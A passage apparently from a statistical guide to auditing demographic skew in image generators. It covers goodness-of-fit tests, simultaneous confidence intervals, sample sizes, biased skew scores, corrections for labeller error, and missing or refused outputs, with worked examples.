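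The usual test for a fixed reference distribution is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test. For each group, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. Adding up the results gives the chi-square statistic. Suppose an auditor labels 140 images with FairFace's seven racial groups and tests them against equal shares, so that the expected count is 20 for every group:

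| Group | Observed | (Observed − 20)² / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 34 | 9.80 |
| Black | 15 | 1.25 |
| East Asian | 22 | 0.20 |
| Southeast Asian | 12 | 3.20 |
| Indian | 17 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | 18 | 0.20 |
| Latino | 22 | 0.20 |
| Total | 140 | 15.30 |

For a balanced generator, the statistic averages 6, one less than the number of groups, because six of the counts determine the seventh. It exceeds 12.6 in 5% of samples and 15.3, the value observed here, in 1.8%. The P value is therefore 1.8%, and the auditor reports a skew. The test doesn't identify the groups responsible, though white faces contribute almost two-thirds of the statistic here.

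When the reference shares are unequal, as they usually are for age bands, each group's expected count is n times its share. The chi-square test ignores the order of the bands, so it can miss a slight but steady shift towards younger ages that a comparison of average ages would detect.

The 1.8% is an approximation, which again needs an expected count of at least five in every group. An exact test adds up the multinomial probabilities of all sets of counts with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. With ten images and seven groups, there are only 8,008 possible sets. If five of the ten images show white people, two show another group and three other groups appear once each, the exact P value is 5.9% and the approximate one is 5.4%, so half the images can show one group out of seven without a significant result.

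The approximation is much worse when the reference includes a rare group. Suppose the reference shares are 60%, 39.8% and 0.2%, and a sample of 100 images contains 59, 39 and 2 people from these groups. The approximate P value is 0.03%, but the exact one is about 1.7%. Larger samples can have too many possible sets of counts to check one by one (about 12 billion for 140 images in seven groups), so software can simulate the exact test instead. The software draws perhaps 10,000 random samples from the reference distribution and reports how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

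### Intervals that hold for every group

If an auditor computes a separate 95% interval for each of seven groups, at least one could miss its true share in up to 35% of audits. Goodman's *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (1965) solves this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the groups. With seven groups, 2.69 replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula. The interval for white faces in the example then runs from 16.0% to 35.1%, which excludes the equal share of 14.3%. The other six intervals all include it.

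Goodman compared this method with an earlier one, using data on 870 failed machines with ten types of failure. The earlier intervals were about 50% longer than they needed to be. They were meant to have at most a 10% chance that one or more would miss the true value, but the actual chance was below 0.2%. The R package *MultinomialCI* implements another method, by Sison and Glaz, and is based on code written for small counts in many groups.

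For planning, the statistician Steven Thompson worked out in 1987 how many samples bring every share within a chosen margin at once, whatever the true shares are. For 5 points and 95% confidence, the answer is about 510, compared with 385 for a single share. The worst case is three equal groups, where the required number is

n = 2.394² × (1/3) × (2/3) / 0.05²

The multiplier 2.394 gives each of the three intervals a third of the 5% error rate. Adding groups raises the multiplier, but it also makes the shares smaller, which lowers their standard errors by a larger factor. Thompson's figure therefore applies whether there are seven groups or 42. A margin of 3 percentage points requires about 1,416 outputs.

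An auditor who can guess the shares may need fewer outputs. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, a medical statistics paper, gives a formula based on Goodman's method that uses the expected shares. It requires 355 outputs for seven roughly equal groups. But if one of the seven has a 60% share, it requires 695, more than Thompson's worst case, because it reserves part of the permitted chance of error for small groups whose estimates are very unlikely to be off by 5 points.

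Pollsters often apply one margin, calculated for a share of 50%, to every answer in a poll. Fitzpatrick and Scott (1987), in *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, show that for small error rates, the chance that at least one share misses by more than this margin is at most twice the error rate for a single share. A 5-point margin at 99% confidence requires 664 outputs. With that many, all the estimated shares are within 5 points of their true values at least 98% of the time.

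### How combinations use up a sample

Seven races, two genders and three age bands make 42 combinations, or cells. An audit of 400 images averages 9.5 images per cell. Even if the generator is perfectly balanced, three or four cells would typically contain five images or fewer, and two or three would contain 15 or more. A reader could easily mistake this spread for evidence that the generator draws some combinations three times as often as others.

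Fisheries researchers have a similar problem when they sort fish by length. McGrath, in *Precision estimates and suggested sample sizes for length-frequency data*, suggests a sample of at least ten times the number of length classes, because precision falls quickly below that. For 42 cells, the bare minimum would be 420 images. A cell with ten of the 420 images has an estimated share of 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 4.3%.

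Real generators are rarely balanced, so some cells contain far fewer images than average. If 4% of the people a generator draws are Black, 10% of the people of each race are elderly, and half of those elderly people are women, then elderly Black women make up 0.2% of the outputs. A sample of 400 images would have a 45% chance of containing none, and a sample would need 2,500 images to contain five on average.

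Auditors can get more images of a rare combination by naming a group in the prompt. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for image generators, did this with SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The prompt "tennis player" produced 50.9% women. The share fell to 40.0% when the prompt specified Black players, 35.3% for East Asian players and 21.9% for South Asian players. But naming the group changes what the audit measures. The 21.9% figure, for example, doesn't measure how often South Asian women appear when the prompt is just "tennis player".

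An auditor can also choose a few combinations in advance and merge the rest. For example, an auditor concerned about older women could compare women and men within the oldest age band, without splitting them by race.

### Four common scores

Researchers often summarise all the shares in one number. Here are four common scores, with their values for the 140 images above. In the formulas, p̂ is a group's observed share and q is its reference share.

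- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between p̂ and q. It is 18/140, or 0.13, because 18 images would have to change group to make the counts equal.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence** is the sum of p̂ × ln(p̂/q), which is 0.051 here. Some papers swap p̂ and q, and the score then becomes infinite if any group in the reference is missing from the sample.
- **Entropy** is minus the sum of p̂ × ln(p̂), and is higher when the groups are more even. Its value is 1.895, compared with a maximum of ln(7), or 1.946. The gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares.
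- **The largest group's share** is 34/140, or 24%.

The first two scores are zero only when the sample matches the reference exactly, and with equal reference shares, all four take their most balanced value only when the groups are exactly equal. Random samples are almost never that exact. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over many audits when estimating one group's share, but in these scores every error counts as skew, whichever group it favours.

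How large this effect is depends on the number of groups k and the number of outputs n. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives a formula for the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve when n is large, and notes that raw shares roughly match it. The formula adds up the errors of all the groups, so the corresponding total variation distance is half as large:

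average distance ≈ ½ × √( 2(k − 1) / (πn) )

This is also the average measured distance from equal shares for a balanced generator. The table gives average scores for balanced generators, whose true values are 50% in the second column and zero in the other two.

| Images | Larger gender's share | Total variation distance, 7 groups | Total variation distance, 42 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 0.32 | 0.79 |
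| 50 | 56% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The measured Kullback–Leibler divergence of a balanced generator averages about (k − 1)/(2n) for k groups and n images, and the measured entropy falls short of its maximum by the same amount. With seven groups, that is 0.06 for 50 images and 0.003 for 1,000. A fair comparison of scores from audits with different numbers of images has to allow for this difference.

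### A score from ten images per profession

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, tested a method for reducing gender bias. They generated ten images for each of 83 professions, took the share of the more common gender in each set of ten, and averaged these shares into a score called Skew. Stable Diffusion XL scored 83.25% without the method and 81.57% with it.

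A perfectly balanced generator would score about 62% on this scale, so the useful range is 62% to 100%. Small skews also barely raise the score. A generator that draws 60% men for every profession scores 64.7% on average, only 2.4 points more than a balanced one. At 80% men the distortion almost disappears, because ten images very rarely contain more women than men. Stable Diffusion XL's high score therefore reflects a real skew, but the score would be a poor test of whether a much better method had achieved balance.

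The improvement of 1.68 points equals 14 images out of 830. If the two sets of images are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1 to 2 points, depending on how the skew is spread across professions, so chance could easily produce this gap. Using the same seeds before and after treatment could make the comparison more precise, but only an analysis of the matched images would show by how much.

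Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no confidence interval, but argue that using ten runs accounts for randomness. Ten runs reduce the variation but don't remove the upward bias. The paper has a better argument for taking the larger share within each profession. A generator that draws only women as nurses and dancers and only men as doctors and engineers would look balanced if the auditor pooled all four professions, but its Skew score is 100%.

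A score can also be stable without being accurate. Luo and colleagues compare generated and reference shares with a score based on the angle between the two sets of numbers, where 1 means a perfect match. They use eight images per prompt and report that one image per prompt gives nearly the same result, with a variance of 0.97%. But for a profession that is half female, any single image scores 0.854, whether it shows a man or a woman. With eight images, an all-male generator still scores 0.854, while a balanced one averages 0.975. We would therefore expect one and eight images to give similar scores if a generator almost always draws the same group for a given prompt, but not if it is balanced.

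### Making scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to simulate a balanced generator with the same prompts and number of images. The simulation draws random genders for 83 sets of ten images, calculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. For Skew, 95% of the simulated scores would fall between about 60% and 64%. Publishing this range beside the 83.25% would show readers that the skew is real and how far the score could fall if the generator were balanced. If the reference shares are unequal, the simulation should use those shares.

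Some scores have simple corrections. The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where k is usually the number of groups that appeared in the sample. For the 140 images, this reduces the divergence from equal shares, originally 0.051, to about 0.030. Total variation distance is harder to correct because its upward bias depends on the true shares. A balanced generator would score 0.08 on average with 140 images, but subtracting 0.08 from the observed 0.13 would overcorrect if the generator is skewed.

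The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, can mislead when used with these scores. It draws samples at random from the observed images, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Suppose an audit finds five men and five women in ten images. The observed larger share is 50%, but the bootstrap samples average 62%, because resampling adds a second round of chance error. Subtracting this apparent bias of 12 points from the observed share would give 38%, but the larger of two groups can't have a share below 50%. The bootstrap also can't produce a group that is missing from the original sample. It works better with large counts and a skew well away from zero.

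Whatever score they choose, auditors should publish the count for every group and prompt, so that readers can compute intervals, use a different reference or merge groups. Composite scores lose even more information than simple ones, because two models could get the same score for quite different faults. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) scores each model on 300 images of objects by combining three measures, including how often images fail to show the requested object and how often models add or leave out objects.

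### Detecting a skew and learning the shares

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called uniformity testing. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) defines it as telling an exactly uniform distribution apart from one whose total variation distance from uniform is at least ε. With k groups, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to √k/ε². Learning all the shares to within a distance of ε takes a number proportional to k/ε², as *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) explains. If the number of groups grows a hundredfold, detection therefore takes ten times as many samples, while learning the shares takes a hundred times as many.

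The paper on collision-based testers shows why detecting a skew can take so few samples. The test counts pairs of outputs that fall in the same cell, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. A hundred images contain 4,950 pairs. If 42 cells have equal shares, about 118 of these pairs will match, and that number typically varies by about 11 by chance. If half the cells are instead 60% more common and the other half 60% less common, the distance from equal shares is 0.3 and about 160 pairs will match. The auditor can detect this skew even though an average cell contains only 2.4 images, far too few to estimate its share.

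The inflated total variation distance from the previous tables also works well as a test. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) proves that comparing this distance with a suitable cut-off is as good as any test, up to a constant factor. This works even in small samples, where the observed distance is far too large for a uniform distribution but larger still for a skewed one, and a simulated cut-off makes use of that difference. Researchers had assumed that the inflation ruled out using the distance this way in small samples.

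According to the historical review in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023), testing against any fixed reference, such as workforce statistics, also takes order √k/ε² samples in the worst case. Comparing two unknown distributions, such as those of two generators, takes the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

When there are many groups, measuring the size of a skew takes many more samples than detecting it. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) shows that with k groups and about k/ln(k) samples, even the best estimator of the distance from uniform has a substantial error. An accurate score therefore takes almost as many samples as estimating every group's share.

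For the number of groups in a typical audit, the constant factors matter more than these growth rates. The table below gives approximate sample sizes for a distance of 0.1. The detection column assumes a chi-square test with 80% power and a skew spread evenly over all the groups, which is the hardest kind of skew to detect.

| Groups | Detect a skew of 0.1 | Learn the shares to an average distance of 0.1 |
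|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 16 |
| 7 | 330 | 95 |
| 42 | 700 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 16,000 |

Detection needs fewer samples only beyond about 42 groups. With fewer groups, it needs more because the test must strictly limit both false alarms and missed skews, whereas the last column only limits the average error. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, argues that growth rates alone can't guide the design of a test, and derives the constant for large numbers of groups. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the formula gives 0.88 × √k/ε². That is about 2,800 samples for 1,000 groups, close to the figure in the table, but only 230 for seven groups, which is too low. Auditors with few groups can find the right number by simulation. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this is practical because, for most tests of uniformity, the skew that is hardest to detect has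 a simple form, with some groups raised by an equal amount and the rest lowered by an equal amount.

A skew concentrated in one group is much easier to detect. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (2021) shows that when only a few groups deviate and the sample is large enough, tests based on the largest single deviation achieve the best possible growth rate. Suppose one of 42 cells contains 12.4% of the outputs instead of 2.4%, a distance of 0.1. An auditor who checks whether any cell contains nine or more of 100 images detects this more than 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

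For rare groups, total variation distance is a poor guide to both harm and sample size. If a generator never depicts a group that should make up 1% of its outputs, the distance is only 0.01, and the worst-case calculation for seven groups gives a sample size of about 33,000 images. A chi-square test would detect this skew with about 1,000 images, because it divides by the small expected count. An auditor who decided in advance to look for that group needs only 299 images.

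## Correcting for labelling mistakes

Every interval so far assumes that each output has the right label. If the labeller makes mistakes, a larger audit can give a narrower interval around a wrong value. An auditor can correct the estimate using the labeller's error rate in each direction, but the correction widens the interval, and the error rates are themselves uncertain.

### A precise wrong answer

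Teo and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of this problem in image generators. They took about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and paid online workers to label them. By these hand labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces were women. The researchers then drew 30 random batches of 400 faces from the labelled set and ran a gender classifier on them. The classifier was about 97% accurate, yet it estimated the share of women at 61.0%, with a 95% interval from 60.2% to 61.8%.

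The estimate was too low because the classifier correctly labelled 98.3% of men but only 94.7% of women. Among 1,000 faces, 642 of them women, it would label about 34 women as men and 6 men as women, and so count 614 women. This imbalance lowers the estimate by 2.8 points, which is most of the 3.2-point error.

If the classifier's estimates centre on 61.0%, a 95% interval contains the true share in about 90% of audits with 100 images. With 1,000 images that falls to 45%, and with 10,000 it is close to zero. With more than about 900 images, the labelling error is larger than the margin of sampling error.

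A weaker classifier correctly labelled 80.1% of the women and 91.9% of the men. Its estimate of the share of women was 53.2%, with an interval from 52.6% to 53.8%. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points would have declared this generator balanced.

The size of the error also depends on the true share. Teo and colleagues tested a classifier with nearly equal error rates on photograph sets with known shares. When half the people were women, the mistakes cancelled out and the measured share was almost exactly right. When the true share was 90%, the classifier measured 88.0%. The error can be much larger when the two error rates differ widely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a paper about language models that grade answers, gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A gender labeller that classified 90% of women and 30%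 of men as women would measure 60% women for a balanced generator.

### Working backwards from the labels

Let t be the true positive rate, the probability that the labeller recognises a woman, and f the false positive rate, the probability that it labels a man as a woman. If the true share of women is p, the expected share of "woman" labels is

q = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

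For the better classifier, t is 0.947 and f is 1 − 0.983, or 0.017. The corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017)/(0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%, which is within half a percentage point of the hand-labelled share.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to measure how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation. Teo and colleagues derived the formula from a statistical model of the classifier and named their method CLEAM. In their tests for gender and black hair on the two GANs, CLEAM cut the average error from 8–10% of the true share to about 1%.

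Dividing by t − f also makes the standard error 1/(t − f) times as large, so keeping the same margin of error takes 1/(t − f)² times as many outputs. That is 1.16 times as many for the better classifier and 1.93 times as many for the weaker one. An audit planned with 385 outputs for a margin of 5 points would need about 445 with the first and 740 with the second. If t equals f, the labels contain no information about the share and the formula would divide by zero.

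Comparisons between generators suffer less from labelling mistakes if the error rates are the same for both, because the mistakes largely cancel in the difference. Teo and colleagues warn that some published improvements from bias-reduction methods are smaller than the labelling error. For one method, which gives some training images more weight, the published relative improvement was 2.35%, while the smallest error in the GAN tests was 4.98%. This comparison overstates the problem, because the same classifier labels the images before and after treatment. When they retested the method, the share of women fell by 4.7 percentage points without the correction (from 72.7% to 68.0%) and by 4.8 points with it (from 73.8% to 69.0%).

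If the labeller's error rates differ between generators, a comparison can rank the generators in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this problem for language models that share one set of measured error rates. Suppose generator A draws 52% women, often in a painterly style, and generator B draws 50%, all photographic. The labeller recognises 90% of A's women and 98% of B's, and mislabels 2% of the men from either. An auditor who corrects both results using the average recognition rate of 94% would report 49.7% women for A and 52.2% for B.

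### Rare groups

False positives can swamp a rare group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 10,000 outputs, and the labeller recognises 95% of its members but also assigns 2% of everyone else to it. It finds 95 of the 100 members and adds 198 other people, so the observed share is 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. A formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the proportion of positive labels that are right:

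t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Here it is 32%, so two in three people labelled as members of the group don't belong to it.

The correction recovers the 1% only if the auditor knows the false positive rate precisely. If the auditor assumed a rate of 1% instead of 2%, the corrected share would be about 2%. With an assumed rate of 3%, it would be slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers' comments are similar, replaces negative results with zero. A zero obtained this way may mean that the assumed error rates are wrong, so it doesn't show that the group is absent.

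Even an unbiased measurement of the error rates may be too imprecise. If an auditor estimates the 2% false positive rate from 500 faces outside the group, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected share a margin of error of about ±1.3 points, however many outputs the generator produces. That margin is larger than the share itself.

Checking the positive labels by hand is usually better. In this example, people would check 293 images and find the 95 real members. They would also need to check a random sample of the other 9,707. If they found no members among 500 of these, the rule of three would put the number missed at no more than about 58, so the group would make up between 0.95% and 1.5% of the 10,000 outputs.

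### Where the error rates come from

Auditors often measure a classifier's error rates on photographs, and those rates may not apply to generated faces. Teo and colleagues checked this for StyleGAN2. Their better classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in photographs, and 94.0% and 98.4% in generated images, so the error rates from photographs were a good guide. But the generator had been trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits that supplied the test photographs. Images from a model that draws people in many styles, poses and settings could differ much more from any photograph collection.

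Error rates also differ between groups. The FairFace classifier is often used to label race. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an analysis of a large image collection, cites its accuracy as 93.7% for white faces and 75.4% for non-white faces. A single overall accuracy figure would hide this gap and would change with the mix of faces.

With several groups, the auditor needs the probability of every possible mix-up. Teo and colleagues put these probabilities in a table with one column per true group and one row per label, then solve one equation per group to get the corrected shares. The correction works badly when the labeller can hardly tell two groups apart. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two models labelled 73–84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian.

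Suppose a labeller marks 80% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian and 5% of East Asian faces as Southeast Asian. If a generator draws 10% of each group, the labels will show 17.5% East Asian and 2.5% Southeast Asian people. The auditor can still estimate the true split, because Southeast Asian faces have a 20% chance of being labelled "Southeast Asian" and East Asian faces have a 5% chance. But with such a small difference, estimating the split to the same margin of error takes about 19 times as many images as it would with a perfect labeller. Merging the two groups avoids the problem, since the combined 20% is correct, but it hides any skew between them.

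Finally, the error rates are estimates from a limited number of test images. If the auditor measured them on m₁ women and m₀ men, the standard error of the corrected share is

√( q(1 − q)/n + p² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (t − f)

Only the first term shrinks as the number of outputs, n, grows. CLEAM's intervals leave out the other two terms, which is reasonable only when the test set is large. With a test set of 250 women and 250 men, uncertainty in the better classifier's error rates alone would give the corrected share a margin of ±2.0 points.

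Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval that extends well below zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this simple interval is known to perform poorly.

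The paper on AI reviewers uses a bootstrap instead. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the main data and draws new error rates from the range consistent with the test set. The interval is the middle 95% of the corrected results.

### Combining machine and human labels

An auditor can have people label a random subset of the audit's own outputs instead of relying on error rates measured on photographs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few human labels with many machine labels. It adds the average human correction in the small set to the machine's result for the large set.

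Suppose an auditor generates 10,500 images and sends a random 500 to human labellers. The classifier labels all 10,500 and finds 61.0% women among the 10,000 that the humans didn't label. In the subset of 500, it labels 17 women as men and 3 men as women, so it undercounts women by 14, or 2.8% of the subset. Adding 2.8 percentage points to 61.0% gives a corrected estimate of 63.8%.

The standard error combines the chance error in the large set with the uncertainty in the correction. In the subset, the classifier's label differs from the human one in 20 of 500 images, or 4%, and the average difference is 2.8 points. This gives

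√( 0.61 × 0.39/10,000 + (0.04 − 0.028²)/500 )

or 1.0 point, for a margin of ±2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±4.2 points, and matching the combined method would take about 2,260 human labels. More machine labels wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±1.7 points.

The method makes no assumptions about the classifier, which can be biased or err more often on some faces than others. However, the subset that people label has to be random. If they label only the faces that are hard for the classifier, the correction will exaggerate its mistakes. The human labellers also shouldn't see the classifier's labels, which could influence theirs.

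A poor classifier can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the machine labels by a factor λ, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased.

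The table compares the methods for 500 human labels and 10,000 machine labels when the true share is 64.2%. The Rogan–Gladen column uses error rates estimated from the same 500 human-labelled images.

| Machine labeller | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | ±4.2 points | ±2.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.9 |
| Weaker classifier | ±4.2 | ±4.6 | ±3.5 | ±3.1 |
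| Coin toss | ±4.2 | No estimate | ±6.2 | ±4.2 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the prediction-powered interval is narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval in large samples, unless the labeller is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbot answers. A language model guessed each choice, and the methods used human labels for 10% of the data. In several tests, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always did, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the tuned prediction-powered intervals.

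Each dataset had only 41 to 49 human labels, and a simple interval from these alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. The language models predicted people's choices so badly that the model labels added nothing useful. Gender classifiers are usually far more accurate, so auditors can expect a larger benefit from using them, but they should compare the result with the human-only interval before relying on it. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains useful when nobody can label the outputs by hand, for example when an auditor reanalyses published shares.

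### Vision-language models as labellers

Many recent audits label images with vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. For their benchmark, Luo and colleagues compared the labels from several of these models, and from the older image-text model CLIP, with those of ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of the models.

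| Labeller | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, further trained on FairFace | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

A labeller that is perfect for one attribute can therefore be poor for another. The same labeller's accuracy also varies between studies. CLIP labelled gender correctly 87.2% of the time here, but about 98.7% on the celebrity portraits that Teo and colleagues used.

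*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP and FairFace were over 99% accurate on gender and 95–96% accurate on race. It tested them on images generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the prompt as the correct answer. This is an easy way to test a labeller on generated faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also used it, after finding that FairFace was right about gender in 97% of photographs, race in 90% and age in 73%.

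However, the picture may not match the prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model that drew a man every time it was asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". A labeller that correctly identified a man would be marked wrong. Explicit prompts may also make a labeller look more accurate than it would be in an audit with neutral prompts. A model asked for a Black woman may draw a more typical face than it would for "a person", and typical faces are easier to label.

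Dai and colleagues also compared two vision-language models as judges of whether an image showed a stereotypical attribute, its opposite or neither. One found the stereotype in 52.5% of images from neutral prompts and the other in 37.0%. The judges differed mainly in how often they answered "neither", and they gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of the images. When each judge's "neither" answers are excluded, both found the stereotype in 91% of the remaining images. An auditor could easily mistake the original gap of 15.5 points for a difference between generators.

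### Faces that people disagree about

Correcting a machine's labels moves the estimate towards what human labellers would have said, but people don't always agree. Dai and colleagues had twelve people rate how strongly each of 300 generated images showed a stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. The raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

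Maluleke and colleagues collected new race labels for 1,000 photographs from FairFace and found 76% agreement with the original human labels. Their classifier's 84% accuracy also measures agreement with a particular group of people, because the labels record perceived race. Different annotators could change both the classifier's error rates and the corrected share.

The usual remedy is to have several people label each image and take the majority label. If three annotators each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used three annotators for 10,000 generated faces. The annotators so rarely agreed on whether a face had skin type III or IV on the Fitzpatrick scale that the researchers merged the two types.

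A majority vote works less well for truly ambiguous faces, because annotators disagree due to the image itself, not because they make mistakes. Suppose 450 of 1,000 images clearly show women, 350 clearly show men, and 200 are androgynous, each seen as a woman by 60% of viewers. The majority of a large panel would label all 200 as women, making the measured share of women 65%. With three annotators per image, the expected share is 58%. Counting each image as the fraction of viewers who see a woman gives 57%.

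The last figure best fits an audit of perceived gender, since it is the probability that a random viewer of a random image sees a woman. It also doesn't depend on the number of annotators. But a publisher who wants to know how many pictures most readers would see as showing women needs the majority figure. Auditors should choose one of the two figures in advance and publish the individual votes, so that readers can calculate the other one.

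### Outputs without a label

Some outputs may never get a label because the generator refuses the request, the face is hidden, or the labeller cannot decide. Luo and colleagues query their labelling model again when it returns "unknown" and discard the image if it keeps failing. Maluleke and colleagues excluded faces that annotators marked "Cannot Determine" when they compared the shares of Black and white people. Like the face filters described earlier, these exclusions can shift the measured shares.

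An auditor can instead calculate how far the unlabelled outputs could change the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have no label and 540 of the other 900, or 60%, show women. If all the unlabelled images showed men, the share of women would be 54%. If they all showed women, it would be 64%. This range is 10 points wide because 10% of the labels are missing, so a larger sample with the same proportion missing would not narrow it. With 1,000 images, the usual margin for sampling error extends the range to about 51% to 67%.

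This range still lies above 50%, so the auditor can report a skew without assuming anything about the unlabelled images. In general, if a fraction u of the labels is missing, a group's share of the labelled outputs must exceed 0.5/(1 − u) for its lowest possible share of all outputs to be above half. With 10% of labels missing, that threshold is 55.6%, plus a margin for chance.

People can narrow the range by labelling some of the unlabelled images by hand. If they check all 100 and can identify 80, only 20 remain unknown and the range shrinks to 2 points. This doesn't help with refused requests, which leave no image to label. Dai and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of their requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. If half the people in the images Nano Banana 2 did return were women, the share for all requests could be between 39% and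 61%.

Whether refusals matter depends on how the share is defined. An auditor measuring what users see can leave refusals out, because a refused user gets no image, and report the refusal rate separately. To estimate what the model would generate without its filters, the auditor has to treat refusals as missing data. Refusals can also distort a comparison between generators. Most of Nano Banana 2's missing images were for prompts about race, religion and professions, so an average over its returned images gives these topics less weight than an average for a model that returns an image for every prompt.

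A less cautious approach is to reweight the labelled outputs. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test, and they were on average younger and more educated than the rest. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them, which raised the estimate from 5.3% to 5.4%. The worst-case range would have been 4.9% to 12.7%. Reweighting is much more precise, but it assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to have HIV whether or not they refused. An auditor could reweight labelled images by prompt and image style in the same way. The assumption would fail if a filter blocked pictures of women more often than pictures of men for the same prompt and style, and the auditor couldn't detect this from the labelled images alone.

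## Sampling across prompts and sessions

Most of the calculations so far treat an audit's outputs as independent draws. But many audits pool outputs from several prompts, and outputs from the same prompt are usually more alike than outputs from different prompts. An auditor with 1,600 images from four prompts can describe the outputs for those four prompts precisely, but may still know little about how the generator depicts people in general.

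### Four hundred images for each of four prompts

Roberto Balestri's audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". In early 2026, Balestri generated 400 images per prompt with each of two models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, using default settings and no fixed seeds. Software found a face in all 3,200 images and labelled its gender, race and age. The table gives the share of men.

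| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The software labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images as white, and 95.9% of those in Gemini's. It labelled the people in GPT's other 50 images as Black (38), Latino (six) or Asian (six), and those in Gemini's other 65 as Latino (42) or Middle Eastern (23). Balestri describes the racial pattern as stable across prompts, but the paper's race table gives only a total for each generator.

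Gemini produced a large majority of women for every prompt, but the number of men rose from two in 400 for "someone" to 54 in 400 for "a human being". That difference is far larger than chance would produce, although the paper also calls the effect of wording on Gemini's gender balance negligible.

### Two intervals for the same average

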